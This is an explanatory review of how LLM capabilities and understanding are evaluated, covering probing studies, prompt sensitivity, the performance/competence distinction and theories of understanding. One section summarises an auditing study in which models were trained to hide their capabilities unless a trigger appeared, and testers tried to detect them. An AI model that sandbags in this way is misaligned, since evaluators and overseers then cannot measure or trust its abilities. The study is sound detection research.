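In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they classified by whether most questions mainly require recall or reasoning. They examined the activations of only three of these models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

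One signal was attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the prompt. On all three benchmarks tested, entropy in Qwen2.5-7B varied more while the model wrote wrong answers than while it wrote right ones. A second signal, sparsity, is the share of activations close to zero. It differed between benchmarks, but not significantly between the recall and reasoning groups. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt also considerably changed how the benchmarks ranked by sparsity. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about knowledge or reasoning from sparsity alone.

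They also trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the model's activations just before it answered. The table shows how far the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B exceeded always choosing the most common correct letter, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Main demand | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | Recall | 69 |
| BioMixQA (biomedicine) | Recall | 22 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Reasoning | 18 |
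| MathQA (mathematics) | Reasoning | 11 |

In the other two models, the probes did little better on the reasoning benchmarks than always guessing the most common letter would. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompt formats. But for Qwen, most of it comes from SciQ, since the probes did only slightly better on BioMixQA than on LogiQA. Low results are also to be expected on problems that take several steps, because the model has not yet worked through them.

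When Wang and colleagues removed the correct option and made "none of the above" the right answer, accuracy fell sharply on SciQ for all six models tested, and the median fall across SciQ and MathQA was 34.6 points. The models may often recognise a correct option that they can't produce, although they may also be reluctant to choose "none of the above". The high SciQ result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the probe predicts which of the supplied options is correct.

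Wang and colleagues decline to make causal claims because they did not patch activations or disable any part of the models. They describe their results as associations that may partly reflect the wording of prompts and answer options. They also warn that a failed probe doesn't show that information is absent. To find out whether a model uses the information a successful probe detects, researchers would have to change the activations that encode it and see whether the model's answer changes.

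### Small models and chosen prompts

Causal methods avoid that problem, but their results may still depend on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context* tested 31 models by giving them a false statement about a capital and then asking them to name the capital. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question alone changed the share of answers from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Adding a paragraph about plant cells after the false statement raised the share of false answers in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%, but often lowered it in other model families. A tracing study that uses one prompt format may therefore describe how a model handles that format, not how it generally chooses between memory and context.

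One internal result was more consistent. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction, in every family the remembered and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows where in the model a preference becomes visible, but not what caused it.

These internal studies are also limited by model size. The largest models have around 30 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction and function-vector heads mattered about equally in their smallest model, but function-vector heads mattered far more in the larger ones. The mechanisms in current frontier models could differ again.

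## Can these tests show that an ability is missing or that a model understands?

Claims about what frontier models can do, or whether they understand a subject, still depend largely on test scores. People often conclude that a model lacks an ability when it scores badly even with examples in the prompt, and they may conclude that it understands when it makes good use of new information. Both conclusions are claims about what the model is able to do, which go beyond what it did on the test.

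Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, looking for tricks behind a model's successes but treating its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

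### Failures caused by the test

In the sentence "The dogs that the man whom the girls know feeds are hungry", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", which is two clauses away. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such nested sentences better than language models did. But as Millière and Rathkopf point out, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. In 2023, Lampinen made the comparison fairer by putting a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

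The examples may have taught the models something, or only shown them what kind of answer to give. Which of these happened makes little difference to the comparison with people, who had practised too, but it matters for any claim that the models could handle such sentences before seeing the examples. Still, a few examples seem too little to teach nested grammar from nothing.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) studied how much such incidental difficulties matter. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of problem, each in a more and a less demanding version. In the more demanding grammar test, the prompt contained two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and the model had to say which was more grammatical. In the less demanding version, the researchers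 compared the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence. For reasoning problems, the model had to write the answer in the more demanding version, but in the other it only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others.

Models generally did better on the less demanding versions. The gap tended to be larger for smaller models, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four kinds of problem. One model, OLMo 7B, also did well on the less demanding versions earlier in its training. So if a small model fails a test that a larger one passes, this may be partly because the small model is worse at handling the demands of the test itself.

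However, the size of the gap depends on the scale. For most of the problems, Hu and Frank used log odds, which is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. Suppose the easier version raises a small model's score from 10% to 30% and a large model's from 60% to 80%. Both gain 20 percentage points, but the gap in log odds is 1.35 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one.

An easy test can also make a model look more capable than it is. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the smaller models ranked the right answer slightly above the tempting one, but they ranked other, stranger answers far above both. They would still pass a test that compares only the right answer with the tempting one.

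Low scores can also result from too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a prompt repeatedly before answering. One prompt was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds with the same weights, it favoured "glow sticks".

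Someone determined to defend a model could blame almost any failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions for discounting a difficulty: it must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as deciding what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code.

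People also have to keep count in the shuffled puzzles, but this seems to cause them less trouble. The dispute is partly about whether following an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy. Testing the models on counting alone would show whether they solve the puzzles when they can do the counting.

Comparing models with people can also involve a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with competence in grammar, while dismissing people's errors as lapses.

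### Models with a concealed ability

When a model fails a test, researchers usually don't know whether it has the ability, so they can't check how well their methods for eliciting abilities work. One solution is to build models that have a known ability but hide it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, did this with two other organisations to study sandbagging, in which a model hides its capabilities during a test.

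*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team trained some models to perform below their real level unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, and added ordinary models as decoys. The other team had to work out which models were underperforming.

The second team tried adding solved examples and many other kinds of text to the prompt, but these did not consistently restore the concealed performance. Some ordinary models improved just as much, sometimes when the added text had nothing to do with the task. A tester who saw little change after adding examples could easily have been wrong to conclude that the ability was missing.

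Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked much better, restoring full performance in all the sandbagging models. But it also improved some of the ordinary models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

An improvement after training also doesn't prove that a model had the ability all along. In one game, the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration. One sandbagging model improved by much more than the amount it had concealed, so the training probably added something new. The researchers also kept the version with the largest improvement from each training run, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

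These cases were artificial, and Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance arising in other ways may be harder to remove. Still, the cases show that failure with examples in the prompt is weak evidence that an ability is missing. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept failing with different formats, plenty of computation and a little training, and if the same methods had revealed the ability in similar models known to have it. It would be stronger still if the training data had never included the relevant material, as with the models trained on filtered data.

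### What it means to have a capability

One success isn't enough to show that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that produces random text. It could produce the right answer to any question by luck, but it would be odd to say that it can do arithmetic.

They propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". This doesn't require intentions. A model "tries" to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding them. They suggest a test with two parts:

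1. The output changes when the researcher changes something relevant to the task.
2. The output stays the same when the researcher changes something irrelevant.

Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. Suppose the prompt also includes an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model still gives the right answer, but changing 23 to 24 no longer changes its output, so the right answer isn't evidence that it can add.

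On this account, examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin also argue that a fair comparison of models should use the prompt that works best for each one, as long as the model doesn't succeed just by repeating information from the prompt. If very little training is enough to produce an ability, they count this as indirect evidence that the model already had it.

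The proposed procedure discards any answer on which the model didn't "try", so a model that guessed at every hard question could still get a high success rate based only on the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin recognise this risk and advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. The two-part test is also difficult to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the text is relevant.

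A model can also succeed reliably at something other than what the test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in question. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

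Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring incidental skills, which a test requires but isn't meant to measure. GSM8K, for instance, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as mathematical reasoning. If a reasoning test requires general knowledge or a strict answer format, researchers should test models on the knowledge and the format alone, then take the results into account. Knowledge is hard to test this way because a model may fail to recall a fact that its weights encode.

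Harding and Sharadin also recommend studying a model's errors. In one of their examples, Phuong and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly and found that the best results came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce. The models could complete the tasks but usually didn't. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, such rare successes are only weak evidence of a capability.

### What would count as understanding?

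Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand anything. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 language researchers, who were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. 51% said yes and 49% said no. Sceptics argue that such models learn the form of language without its meaning because they have no experience of the world. For instance, a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. Supporters point to the models' performance on tests of language and reasoning.

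Models have improved greatly since then, but better scores can't settle the question while people mean different things by "understanding". In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish two main kinds of account. Understanding consists of what a system can do on an ability-based account, and of what is inside the system, such as an accurate representation of how something works, on a model-based one. Some people add that the system must have the right history of contact with the subject, or subjective experience.

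To illustrate the difference, they imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of real measurements and is right on 83% of a test. The other uses the formula

distance = ½ × g × time²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and is right on only 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score would prefer the table. Someone who cares about internal structure would prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour the formula if the test includes new times, since the table has no entries for them.

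### The case for and against

There is a good argument that tests with added information can provide evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues note that many philosophers think of understanding as seeing how things are connected. Someone who sees the connections in a subject can work out what follows from a new fact, what would be different if it were false, and how it applies to an unfamiliar problem. A model that understands a subject should therefore be able to use new information in many tasks, which it couldn't do with memorised answers alone.

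How strongly a result supports understanding depends on how likely it would be without it:

strength of evidence = probability of the result with understanding ÷ probability without it

Suppose that a model with understanding would copy a date from a passage correctly 95% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time. The ratio is about 1.06, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of understanding. If the question asks for a consequence that the passage doesn't mention, the probabilities might be 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4. Four independent successes would then have a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. Varied tasks are valuable because their successes are more likely to be independent. If a single shortcut could produce all four successes, together they may be little more evidence than one.

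Models have often found such shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument used the example of a car thief to say that people convicted of felonies should be allowed to vote, and BERT had to choose between the statements that car theft is a felony and that it is not. BERT did almost as well as people on the test, but other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

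Adding a passage can improve a model's answers for equally shallow reasons. The model may copy from the passage, pick up a helpful cue or follow an example of the expected format. The size of the improvement is also a poor measure of understanding, because a model that already knows a subject well has little room to improve.

A model that needs the passage to answer may still understand the subject, just as a doctor who looks up a dose may understand the drug. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying whether a claim is about the trained model alone or the model with access to outside resources. They compare the second case to asking whether graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper. Failure without retrieved text is therefore weak evidence about what a model can understand with it.

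Even if a model succeeds without shortcuts, it may use methods very different from a person's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this isn't a good reason to dismiss its competence, and they call doing so mechanistic chauvinism. If a model adds numbers in an unfamiliar way that works for new numbers, it can add. They argue that human thinking is a reasonable starting point for deciding what to look for, but that it shouldn't be a requirement.

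Mitchell and Krakauer are more cautious, suggesting that very large models may learn so many statistical patterns that they could use them to score almost perfectly on any test without humanlike understanding. But they also ask whether these patterns should still be called "shortcuts" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding, and consider that this might be a new, nonhuman form of understanding. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether broad success is enough to show understanding or must come from something like human concepts.

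More tests can still reveal weaknesses that don't show up in one good score. Chen and colleagues cite a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but researchers found that longer sequences of its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework in which the questions, answers and explanations can vary with the purpose, though the paper doesn't claim to settle the debate.

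### Explaining the gain from a textbook passage

Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about pendulums, and 70% when its prompt includes a textbook passage. The passage explains that the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is proportional to the square root of its length and doesn't depend on its weight. It also includes a few solved problems, one of which shows that quadrupling a pendulum's length increases this time from 2 seconds to 4.

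The gain could have at least four causes. The passage may have supplied a rule the model lacked, reminded it of a rule it already knew, included answers it could copy, or shown it how to write its answers. Each pair of explanations calls for a different test:

| Possible explanations | Further test | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New rule or reminder | Use a history of pendulum clocks that doesn't state the rule | If scores still rise, the model probably knew the rule |
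| New rule or copying | Change the numbers in the questions so that the answers aren't in the passage | A gain from copying disappears |
| New rule or format | Use a passage on another subject with solved problems in the same format | Only a gain from the format remains |
| Reminder or copying | Put wrong answers in the solved problems but leave the rule unchanged | A model that copies gives the wrong answers |
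| Reminder or format | Remove the passage and add an instruction about the format | Only a gain from the format remains |
| Copying or format | Mark every answer by its meaning, however the model wrote it | A gain from the format disappears |

Suppose the researchers change the numbers, and the model scores 39% without the passage and 67% with it. The gain is still 28 points, so copying explains little of it. On the original questions, the model scores 45% with the passage on another subject, which also serves as placebo context. The format and the extra text together therefore explain about 5 of the original 30 points. The model scores 62% with the history of pendulum clocks in the same format, so reminders could explain another 17. The last 8 points could come from learning the rule, or from the rule being a better reminder than the history.

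None of this would show whether the model understands pendulums. To investigate that, the researchers could ask about consequences that the passage doesn't mention. If a pendulum clock runs slow, should its owner shorten the pendulum or use a heavier weight? Would the clock run faster or slower on the Moon, where gravity is weaker? They could also replace the rule with an invented one, for example that heavier pendulums swing more slowly and length makes no difference, and ask how to repair a clock under that rule.

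A model that could repeat the invented rule but recommended shortening the pendulum would have failed to connect the rule to the repair. If it recommended the right repair under many different invented rules, its success would be hard to explain by memory, copying or format. Broad enough success of this kind would amount to understanding on an ability-based account. On a model-based account, it would be good evidence of understanding, but researchers would still need to find out what inside the language model was responsible.
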